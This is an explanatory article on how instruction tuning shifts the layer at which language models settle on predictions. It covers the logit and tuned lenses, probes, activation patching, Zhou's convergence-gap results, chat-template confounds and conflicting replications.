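# How instruction tuning changes where in a language model's layers answers form

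## How can an answer be read from the middle of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives the probability of each token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them (about 50,000 for GPT-2, over 250,000 for BLOOM). The model produces a reply one token at a time, adding each new token to the text and predicting again. It processes the text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and gives the probabilities only after the last one. But every layer produces vectors that researchers can inspect, and since 2020 they have had a simple way to turn those vectors into provisional predictions. This lets them follow how an answer forms from layer to layer.

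This also makes it possible to compare models. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model starts as a base model and is then trained further to follow requests. The two make up a model pair, with the same architecture and number of layers but different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether an answer forms at the same depth in both models depends a good deal on which of several reasonable meanings of "form" is used.

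### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each layer then updates these vectors using attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). For each position in the text, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and uses them to mix in information from those positions. An MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the main work of heads as moving and combining information across positions, and that of MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving facts. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is", and only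 attention can bring information about France to that position.

Both kinds of component add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention heads have made their addition. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and the habit of analysing transformers in terms of it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into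 probabilities.

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so it is at least mechanically possible to apply the model's last step early.

### What instruction tuning adds

A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this kind of training, which also includes a real pair of replies. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about deadlines, treaties and calendars. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, also names him, adds his dates in office and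 stops. Both models had the fact but differ in the rest of what they write.

The first stage of instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good replies. The loss function (the quantity that training reduces) is still based on predicting the next token, as in the original training, but developers usually mask out the request so that the model learns to produce replies rather than requests. The training steps are also smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in the original training and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in this stage. Further stages often follow, in which the model learns from people's preferences between whole replies, or from automatic rewards on problems with checkable solutions. A released instruction-tuned model has usually gone through several of these stages, so comparing it with its base model shows their combined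 effect but cannot show which stage produced a given difference.

Tuning also introduces a chat template, a set of fixed markers that open and close each turn of a conversation and label it as the user's or the assistant's. The model's input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the reply starts there. This complicates comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, because no single input matches what both were trained on. If the input includes the template, the base model has to predict the first token of the answer at a marker it never learned to use, but if the template is left out, the tuned model gets text in a different format from the one used in tuning.

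### The logit lens

Take the residual stream after layer 12 of a 32-layer model and feed it straight to the final normalisation and output matrix, as if the other 20 layers had added nothing. The result is a prediction from layer 12. This is the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the formula this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They write the model's real output as $\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} u_k]\, W_U$, where $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, and then set all the later additions to zero. The logit lens works rather well in GPT-2, where the decoded distributions move towards the final one fairly steadily with depth.

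To put a number on "towards", researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If $P$ puts all its probability on one token, the divergence is 0.69 nats when $Q$ gives that token a probability of one half, and 2.3 nats when $Q$ gives it one tenth. The order of the distributions matters because the first supplies the weights in the sum, and different studies use different orders.

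The logit lens can fail because training doesn't force a middle layer to store information in a form that the output matrix can decode. If the first layer of a network rotated every vector by some arbitrary amount and the last layer rotated it back, the outputs would be the same as an ordinary network's, but the lens would decode nonsense at every layer in between. Real networks don't go that far, since each layer only adds to what is there, but the coordinates do drift. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the residual stream, which describes how much its directions vary and which ones vary together, differs more between layers that are further apart and often changes sharply at the last layer. A few dimensions can also have enormous variance at some layers and not at others. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate all the rest. And if the later layers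 always add roughly the same constant, the network can come to rely on that constant, which the lens leaves out.

The logit lens is less reliable for some models than for others. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token is often the input token in more than half the layers. Even where the decoded tokens look sensible, the lens is systematically biased towards some of them. Belrose and colleagues averaged the decoded probabilities over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the averages of the final layer. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits (roughly 3 nats) at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, diverge by 0.0068 bits.

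The logit lens could seriously mislead a comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If tuning changed only the coordinates in which the middle layers represent information, the lens could show answers appearing later in the tuned model even though the computation happened no later.

### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues propose is to learn a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and to apply it before decoding:

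$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix deals with drifting coordinates and the vector with the missing constant. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average divergence between the model's final distribution and the decoded one:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}}(x) \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell(x))\big) \right]$$

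Training a tuned lens takes little compute, with 250 steps on about 66 million tokens in all. Training starts from the identity matrix, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. After training, its predictions are much better than the logit lens's and far less biased. The lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution, right or wrong, so training doesn't reward it for finding correct answers that the model goes on to miss.

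However, because the tuned lens learns to map a layer such as layer 12 to the final output, it may skip steps that the model has yet to carry out. Barez and colleagues raise this worry and point to recent evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The logit lens may therefore show an answer forming too late, because it cannot decode a layer's format, while the tuned lens may show it forming too early, because it has learned which outputs such vectors usually lead to. A difference between two models is stronger evidence if it appears under both lenses rather than only one.

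### Probes and patches

A lens can only give back vocabulary tokens. To look for something else in a layer, such as whether a statement is true or which of four options is correct, researchers train a probe, a small classifier on the layer's activations (the numbers that the layer produces for a given input). A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

with $W$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples and $g$ usually a softmax. The labels come from outside the model, and this makes a probe quite different from a tuned lens: it can recover the right answer from a layer of a model that then outputs the wrong one.

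A probe can also succeed because it picks up on something that merely correlates with the property, or because it has enough capacity to fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. But even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. As Barez and colleagues stress, the later layers may never use it.

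Finding out what information the later layers use requires an intervention, usually activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation, such as the residual stream at the last position after layer 12. They then run the model on a different input, replace the activation at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as normal. If the output shifts towards that of the first input, the saved activation contained something that the later layers use. The saved activation can also come from another model. A base model and its instruction-tuned version suit this well because their activations have the same width.

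Patching also has limits. The result depends on which layer, component and position the researcher picked. And even if the output does not change, the model may still have been using the information, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues make this last point about a related test, which removes information from a layer instead of swapping it.

Information is readable at a layer if a lens or a probe can recover it there, and usable if an intervention at that layer shows that it affects the output. Lens and probe results show only that information is readable. The tuned lens has a little causal support. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output, removed them from the model itself, and found that they tended to matter disproportionately for the model's output as well. This makes the lens more credible,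 but it does not establish that a particular token decoded at layer 12 had any effect at layer 13.

### One answer, several dates

The numbers in this example are invented. A five-layer model receives the prompt "The capital of France is". Its vocabulary has three tokens: "Paris", "Rome" and "a" (as in "a large city"). Decoding each layer at the last position gives the following.

| Layer | Paris | Rome | a | KL(layer ‖ final), nats | KL(final ‖ layer), nats |
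|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 (final) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The layer at which the answer forms depends on how we define forming. "Paris" first ranks top at layer 2, falls behind "a" at layer 3, and stays top from layer 4 on. The distribution is still changing at layer 4, where the probability of "Paris" has yet to rise from 0.60 to 0.90. If the prediction counts as settled once it stays within 0.1 nats of the final one, it settles at layer 5. With a tolerance of 0.5 nats, it settles at layer 4. Using the last column and taking the first layer under 0.5 would give layer 2, although the value exceeds 0.5 again at layer 3.

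We can't infer from the table what a probe would find. A probe trained on many sentences about France and Italy might pick out "Paris" from layer 1, where the lens gives "a" a clear lead. An attention head in layer 1 that copies "France" to the last position would be enough for this. The mapping from France to Paris could then come from the probe's training rather than from the model.

For a patch, the researcher runs "The capital of Italy is", saves the vector at the last position, and puts it into the run about France. Suppose that after layer 1 or layer 2 the swap changes nothing, because heads further up fetch "France" from its own position anyway, and that from layer 3 onwards the model outputs "Rome". By this standard the answer dates from layer 3. (At the top layer the swap is bound to work, as nothing else feeds the prediction. The informative number is the earliest layer at which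 it does.)

These five ways of measuring when the answer forms give layers from 1 to 5, and all of them are valid. They can also disagree about whether two models differ. An instruction-tuned version of this little model could have the same first four layers but a more confident final distribution, with 0.98 on "Paris" and 0.01 on each of the others. "Paris" would take the lead at the same layers as before, but the divergence of layer 4 from the final distribution would rise from 0.36 to 0.96 nats, only because the final distribution has changed. The tuned model would therefore settle later as measured by that divergence, even though the rank of "Paris" at each layer is unchanged.

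*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) uses two measures that do not depend on the endpoint. The first is the number of times the top token changes above a given layer (twice above layer 2 in the table). The second is the distance between each layer's distribution and the next layer's.

Distance to the end also doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. If the model had finished on "Rome", the same calculation would have found the layer where it settled on "Rome", while a probe trained with the correct capitals as labels might still have found "Paris" in an intermediate layer. Instruction tuning could in principle change where a model settles on an answer without changing where the correct answer becomes available, or the reverse.

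A tuned lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, an instruction-tuned descendant, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, so the tuning seems to have left the representations largely intact. But Zhou, in a single-author preprint, decoded the intermediate layers of six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the instruction-tuned models stay farther from their own final predictions until later layers. If the middle layers still represent information in much the same way, something other than a change in representation must cause the delay.

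## Do instruction-tuned models settle on the next token later than base models?

Instruction-tuned models settle on the next token later than base models, on average, in the six model pairs that Zhou compared. But the size of the delay depends heavily on the input format and on which model wrote the text, and the delay disappears under one of Zhou's controls. Outside evidence is limited. One group reports a similar delay in a single pair, but in another group's measurements of two larger pairs, the base and tuned models settle within a layer of each other.

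### The convergence gap

Zhou decodes every layer $\ell$ into a next-token distribution $p_\ell$ and measures how far it is from $p_L$, the distribution that the same model produces at its last layer $L$. This distance is the convergence gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L)$$

Each gap is measured against the model's own final prediction, so two models that end on quite different tokens can still have the same gap. A large gap in the late layers means that the last few layers still change the prediction a lot. To compare a tuned model with its base model, Zhou subtracts the base model's gap from the tuned model's gap over the late layers. A positive result (an excess) means that the tuned model is farther from its own final prediction at that depth.

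The pairs are the base and instruction-tuned releases of Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first five are dense models, which run every token through all their weights. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The models have between 27 and 36 layers, and Zhou decoded between about 164,000 and 1.4 million token predictions for each.

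Late layers are the natural place to look for a difference, because models do most of their settling on the next token there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and found that the divergence from the final prediction starts to drop around the middle of the network. They also found that skipping a single layer in the second half affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but hardly affected predictions at later positions. The second half of the network therefore seems mainly to refine the distribution for the current prediction.

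Zhou's first comparison gives each model its native format, plain text for the base models and the chat template for the tuned ones. Under the tuned lens, the tuned models have larger gaps than the base models through much of the stack in all six pairs. The two Gemma models have different numbers of predictions (1.27 million and 0.81 million), which suggests that each model was reading its own replies at this stage, although Zhou writes that all comparisons use matched text. The larger gaps could therefore come from slower settling, more confident final predictions, the template, or the text itself.

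### Controlling for confidence

As the five-layer example with "Paris" showed, a model with a more confident final distribution has a larger gap at a middle layer, even if the middle layer's prediction is the same. If that layer is split evenly between two tokens, the gap is 0.51 nats when the final probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but 1.61 nats when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

Zhou addresses this by comparing only predictions with similar final distributions, matched on the probability of the top token, the entropy (how spread out the distribution is), and the margin between the top two tokens. Zhou found matches for at least 79.6% of the predictions, and afterwards the averages of the matched features differed by no more than 0.057 standard deviations. The excess remained after matching, at +0.425 nats with the logit lens (interval 0.356 to 0.493) and +0.762 nats with the tuned lens (0.709 to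 0.814). These intervals come from resampling prompts, so they give little information about how the result would carry over to a seventh pair of models.

The excess appears under both lenses, which supports the finding. If tuning had only changed the coordinates of the middle layers, a lens that corrects for coordinates should shrink the excess, but the excess is larger under that lens. This argument assumes that the tuned lenses fit both models of a pair equally well. A lens trained on web text would probably fit a base model on plain text better than a tuned model in the middle of a conversation, and the poorer fit would itself look like a larger gap.

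Another weakness of the logit lens here is that it decodes each model's middle layers with that model's own output matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares these matrices in two pairs of base and tuned models. In Gemma-2-2B, tuning left the 30 leading directions of the matrix almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions that favoured punctuation and brackets in the base model favour Turkish, Korean and English words in the tuned one. With a change that large, identical middle layers would decode differently in the two models. Zhou's six pairs include neither of these, but they do include other models from both families.

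Zhou's matching on confidence, entropy and margin can also miss a difference that affects the gap. The gap weights each token by its probability at the middle layer, so it is very sensitive to tokens that have a substantial probability there but almost none at the final layer. Suppose a middle layer gives a token a probability of 0.1. If the base model's final probability for it is $10^{-4}$, that token contributes 0.69 nats to the gap. If the tuned model's is $10^{-8}$, it contributes 1.61 nats. The two final distributions can still have nearly the same confidence, entropy and margin, because probabilities this small barely affect any of them. So even after matching, a tuned model that pushed the probabilities of unwanted tokens further down could show an excess without settling any later.

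Zhou's two checks without an endpoint are useful for exactly this reason. Both models read identical text, and Zhou measures the movement between neighbouring layers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

This measure can't exceed $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), so tiny probabilities can't inflate it. The tuned models had more movement left, by 0.052 (interval 0.048 to 0.057). They also had 0.203 more changes of top token still to come (0.190 to 0.215), or roughly one extra change per five predictions.

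The count of top-token changes is probably the best single evidence that the tuned models really do settle later, because it depends only on which token ranks first, not on how far ahead it is. But the tuned models were given their native prompt template in these checks, and Zhou reports no results without it.

### The chat template

Comparing models in their native formats changes both the weights and the input. To separate these effects, Zhou ran a replay experiment on four of the dense pairs. The tuned model, using its template, wrote one continuation for each prompt. Zhou fed this text, token by token, through three set-ups: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model with plain text. Every set-up read the same continuation, so differences in the length or wording of replies couldn't affect the result. Zhou also ran the reverse experiment, using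 continuations that the base model had written. The table gives the excess gap measured with the logit lens, in nats, with intervals.

| Who wrote the continuation | Final distributions | Tuned with template minus base | Tuned without template minus base | Effect of template on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | not matched | +1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | +0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) | +0.632 (0.611 to 0.654) |
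| Tuned model | matched | +0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) | +0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) | +0.357 (0.306 to 0.411) |
| Base model | not matched | +0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | +0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) | +0.181 (−0.105 to 0.467) |
| Base model | matched | +0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) | +0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) | −0.106 (−0.274 to 0.111) |

In the top row, the tuned models' gap exceeds the base models' by 1.181 nats with the template. Removing only the template reduces this excess to 0.549 nats, so the template accounts for about half of it. When the final distributions are matched, removing the template reduces the excess from 0.548 to 0.202 nats, so the template accounts for closer to two thirds.

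We can't treat 0.549 (or 0.202) as the effect of tuning on the weights and the rest as an artefact, because neither format is neutral for both models. Without its usual markers, the tuned model may behave more like a base model, which would make the plain-text comparison understate the effect of tuning. Or the unfamiliar input may itself take more layers to process, which would make the comparison overstate it. Zhou treats the native format as the main condition because developers train and release tuned models for use with a template. That is a sensible choice for studying how these models work in practice, but it's less suited to isolating the effect of tuning on the weights.

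Zhou's experiment doesn't include a fourth set-up, the base model reading the template, which would show whether the extra markers delay settling even in a model that wasn't trained on them. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the markers would mean almost nothing to a base model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares the forecasting skill of base and tuned models. For this comparison, it replaces the structured prompts of its main experiments with a plain series of numbers for the models to continue, because base models do not reliably follow chat templates. This removes the format problem for the base models, but the finding applies only to that kind of prompt.

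*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses the same wording for both models, presenting it to the base model as a plain completion prompt and to the tuned model inside its chat template. A difference between the models therefore can't come from the wording, though it could still come from the template's markers.

Even with the same prompt, a layer-by-layer comparison of base and tuned models can compare two different predictions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gave both kinds of model the same request for a short answer. The tuned models answered with their first token, whereas the base models first produced filler. At the position just before the reply, then, the tuned model is settling on an answer and the base model on a filler word. Zhou's replay reduces this problem by fixing the text, but each model's gap still refers to its own prediction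 of the next token, which may differ from the token that actually follows.

### Text written by the base model

The result is weakest in the bottom row of the table. When the models read text that the base model wrote and their final distributions are matched, the excess is about zero with or without the template. Zhou gives this row little weight because the matched features still differed by up to 0.155 standard deviations, more than the limit Zhou had set in advance. Zhou uses only the unmatched row above it, and only to support the direction of the effect.

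The poor balance is a good reason to doubt the zero. However, the interval for the comparison without the template ends at 0.064, and the interval for the same comparison on text by the tuned model starts at 0.158. To explain that difference, the imbalance would have to bias the estimate by a fair amount. A simpler explanation is that the later settling depends on the text and appears mainly when the models read the kind of reply that a tuned model writes.

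*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) provides some separate support for this. It compares the activations of the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. On ordinary web text, the activations at corresponding depths are similar throughout the model. On prompts designed to test instruction following, they are much less similar in the later layers. The study didn't measure when the next token settles, but its results also suggest that the late layers of a tuned model may do something different only when the input requires it.

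The results in the table could be explained equally well by whether each model generated the text itself, rather than by the kind of text. In the top two rows, the tuned model is run on text it generated and the base model on text it didn't generate. In the bottom two rows, the reverse is true. Running both models on replies written by people, in an assistant's style and in other styles, would help to separate these explanations, but Zhou doesn't report such a test.

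### The same confound in a study of refusals

The template problem also affects measurements other than the convergence gap. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked at where in the stack a model builds up a refusal. They decoded the residual stream before and after each MLP to measure how far the MLP shifted it towards refusal words and away from compliance words. They then subtracted the shift for harmless requests from the shift for harmful ones.

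Across 18 pairs of base and tuned models, each run in its native format, the final quarter of the layers supplies 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal in the median base model and 64% in the median tuned model. In this comparison, tuning appears to move refusal towards the end of the network.

Weng and colleagues then repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text, a request followed by "Assistant response:", and measuring at the final colon. The final quarter's share rose in only two pairs, from 21% to 61% in Gemma-3-12B and from 72% to 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, and fell in the other four. The layer with the largest contribution moved later in three pairs, earlier in two, and did not move in one. The median share across the six pairs rose only slightly, from 29% to 33%.

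The total contribution of the MLPs to refusal, however, was larger in the tuned model in all six. So when both models get the same input, the effect is still stronger in the tuned model, but the difference in its depth mostly disappears. This measurement differs from Zhou's and covers only one position and one behaviour, and plain text is as unusual an input for these tuned models as for Zhou's. Still, it shows that a clear and consistent difference in depth can depend mostly on the format, which is a reason to take the template-free columns of Zhou's table seriously.

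### Replications and contrary results

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from research on early exit, which saves time by stopping at a middle layer when the prediction there is already good enough. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) studied which models allow this. They decoded each layer into logits and measured their cosine similarity to the final logits, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In Qwen3-4B, the tuned model's logits became similar to its final logits at a later layer than the base model's did.

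Wei and colleagues show this delay for one pair of models in plotted curves, but don't give a number for its size. Zhou also studied this pair, so their result adds a second method but no new model. If a tuned model became more confident by multiplying all its final logits by a constant, the cosine similarity would stay the same, so this kind of sharpening can't produce the delay. However, the method counts every vocabulary entry equally, including the vast majority of tokens that neither model would ever output at that point.

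Their explanation is that instruction tuning directly optimises the final output. This seems incomplete, because the original training also optimises the final output, and they find a similar change there. Early in the training of Pythia 12B, the similarity to the final layer rises almost linearly with depth. By the end of training, it stays low through the middle layers and climbs only near the top. Further training might therefore tend to make models settle later, even without instruction data. To test this, one could continue training a base model on plain text for as many steps as the tuning took and measure the gap again.

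Zhou's follow-up, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), finds differences between the late layers of base and tuned models in all five dense pairs it tests. But it measures effects on logits rather than when the models settle on a token, and it isn't an independent check because it has the same author.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) contains the contrary evidence. The paper mainly examines whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, also use more of their layers for each token. It compares Qwen2.5 base models with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions and with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One of its measures is the layer at which the logit lens's divergence from the final output drops below half its highest value. The table gives that layer on HellaSwag (choosing the likely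 continuation of a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and AIME24 (competition maths). It covers only the two sizes with true pairs, because at the smaller sizes the base models are special versions for mathematics and the tuned models are not.

| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base (48 layers) | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| 14B distilled from R1 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
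| 32B base (64 layers) | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| 32B distilled from R1 | 58 | 55 | 57 |

The base and instruction-tuned models reach the halfway point within one layer of each other, and the direction of the difference varies. The distilled models, which were also trained further after the base stage, reach it at the same layer as their base models or up to two layers earlier. A second measure is the first layer at which the lens's top five tokens overlap sufficiently with the final top five. By this measure, the base and instruction-tuned models tie in five of six comparisons, and the tuned model is one layer later in the sixth.

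Hu and colleagues concede that the lens measures are somewhat unstable. In one of their smaller models, the 1.5B distilled model, the halfway point is at layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. But the figures in the table are much steadier than that, and instability is an unlikely explanation for so many near-ties.

Model size might explain why this result differs from Zhou's, as Zhou's dense models have 4 to 8 billion parameters. But both results could also be right, because the measures differ. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a base model's gap from its final prediction over five successive layers is 8, 6, 3, 1 and 0 nats, and that the tuned model's is exactly double: 16, 12, 6, 2 and 0. Both fall below half of their maximum at the third layer, so Hu and colleagues would find no difference. Zhou would find the tuned model 1 nat farther from its final prediction at the fourth layer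 and say that it settles later. Whether a consistently larger gap means that a model settles later depends partly on how "later" is defined. The extra changes of top token support "later", since they don't depend on the size of the gap.

The delay may also be small when measured in layers. Zhou's main figures are in nats, and the gap falls quickly near the top of a network. If it falls by half a nat per layer, a difference of 0.425 nats is less than one layer, and a halfway point recorded in whole layers could easily miss it.

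### What the average covers

The convergence gap is an average over every token of a reply, and most of those tokens aren't answers. "The capital of France is Paris." has about seven tokens, and only "Paris" is the answer. If tuning raised the late gap by 0.5 nats on the other six and by nothing on "Paris", the average would still rise by 0.43 nats. Replies from tuned models also contain greetings, headings, list markers and other stylistic tokens, which tuning affects strongly. So an excess gap is compatible with an answer that arrives later, at the same layer, or even earlier. Zhou also exchanges MLPs between the two models of a pair and finds that the late ones move the gap most, but this result has the same limitation because it uses the same kind of average.

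Different kinds of token probably settle in different ways. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top prediction in early layers is often a very common token. Even with a tuned lens trained not to favour "the", it is still the second most frequent prediction in those layers. If an early layer favours a common token and the final prediction is a rarer word, the top prediction must change at least once in between. Running both models on the same text does not ensure that they predict the same mix of words.

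The depth at which a model settles on an answer is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and recorded the layer after which the top-ranked answer letter no longer changed. They tested five models, including Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than right ones, but the correlation was weak (below 0.3 in about 80% of cases), and the probability of the chosen letter rose sharply at around the same layers for both. They did not test whether the instruction-tuned Llama settles later than the base model.

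## Does the correct answer itself become readable, or usable, at a later layer?

The convergence gap doesn't measure whether the model's final prediction is right. To find out when a model has the correct answer, researchers have to ask questions with known answers and look for those answers at each layer. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, do this for several model pairs. In the pair they study most closely, the correct answer is readable at about the same layer before and after tuning, but the layer where patching changes the reply most effectively is several layers later in the tuned model. The patching result comes from very few sentences, and in some other experiments tuning makes information more usable.

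### Three scores for the same sentences

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call these patterns object control and subject control. Only the first verb differs, so a model that always picks the name nearest to "leave" gets every "told" sentence right and every "promised" sentence wrong. Lu and colleagues put together 48 such sentences by hand, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, with equal numbers of the two types. The task is always to choose between the two names.

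They score each model in three ways. For behaviour, they add a prompt and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two possible replies. One prompt asks who will leave, and the other asks the model to choose between two paraphrases. For the output-matrix readout, they run the model on the sentence alone, multiply the residual stream at each layer by $W_U$, and check which name gets the higher logit. This is a logit lens without the final normalisation. For the third score, they train linear probes on the activations at the names and at "leave", holding out one sentence at a time for testing. The readout and probe scores in the table come from whichever layer did best.

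| Model | Question | Paraphrase | Mean behaviour | Best readout | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.542 | 0.646 | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruction-tuned | 0.417 | 0.604 | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.521 | 0.625 | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruction-tuned | 0.479 | 0.542 | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |

In all seven models of the main comparison, the probe scores at least as high as the readout, which scores at least as high as behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models hold information about who leaves but don't use it when they reply.

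Part of that ordering comes from how the scores are calculated. The behaviour score is an average over two prompts, whereas the readout score is the maximum over all layers, and the probe score is the maximum over all layers and five choices of position. Random guessing on 48 two-way questions would score 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the best of a few dozen layers could easily reach 0.6 by chance. The tuned Llama's readout score of 0.583 is therefore no evidence that the answer is there at all. The readout also has an odd target, since nothing about "John promised Mary to leave" makes either name a likely next word.

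The high probe scores could also arise if the probe learned that "promised" goes with the first name and "told" with the second, without the model having worked out who leaves. The benchmark makes this easy, because all eight German "promised" sentences use the same verb. Lu and colleagues checked by holding out every sentence with a given verb and training the probe on the rest. On "promised" sentences, probe accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.500 in the Qwen3-0.6B base model and from 0.903 to 0.472 in the tuned one. In the two small Llama models it fell to 0.250 and 0.083, far below chance, as one would expect if the probe assigned every unfamiliar verb to the nearer name. Only the largest model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, kept its accuracy (0.986 against 0.972). So in the small pairs, much of the probe's accuracy on these sentences may come from recognizing the verb.

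### Does tuning harm use more than encoding?

Lu and colleagues report that instruction tuning lowers Qwen3-0.6B's mean behaviour score by 14.1% and its best probe score by 11.2%, so behaviour falls more in percentage terms. In absolute terms, the probe score falls more, by 0.105 compared with 0.084 for behaviour. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe score falls more on both scales, with a 23.0% drop compared with 11.0% for behaviour. The researchers also tested three other pairs of base and tuned models, and the five pairs together show no consistent pattern.

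| Pair | Change in mean behaviour | Change in best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.084 | −0.105 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.063 | −0.028 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.063 | −0.187 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | −0.208 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | −0.093 | +0.063 |

Gemma-4 E4B is the only model in which behaviour falls by more than the probe score, and Lu and colleagues treat it as a special case because its architecture differs in several ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, tuning improves behaviour. The 95% intervals for single accuracies are 0.23 to 0.42 wide, which is larger than any change in the table.

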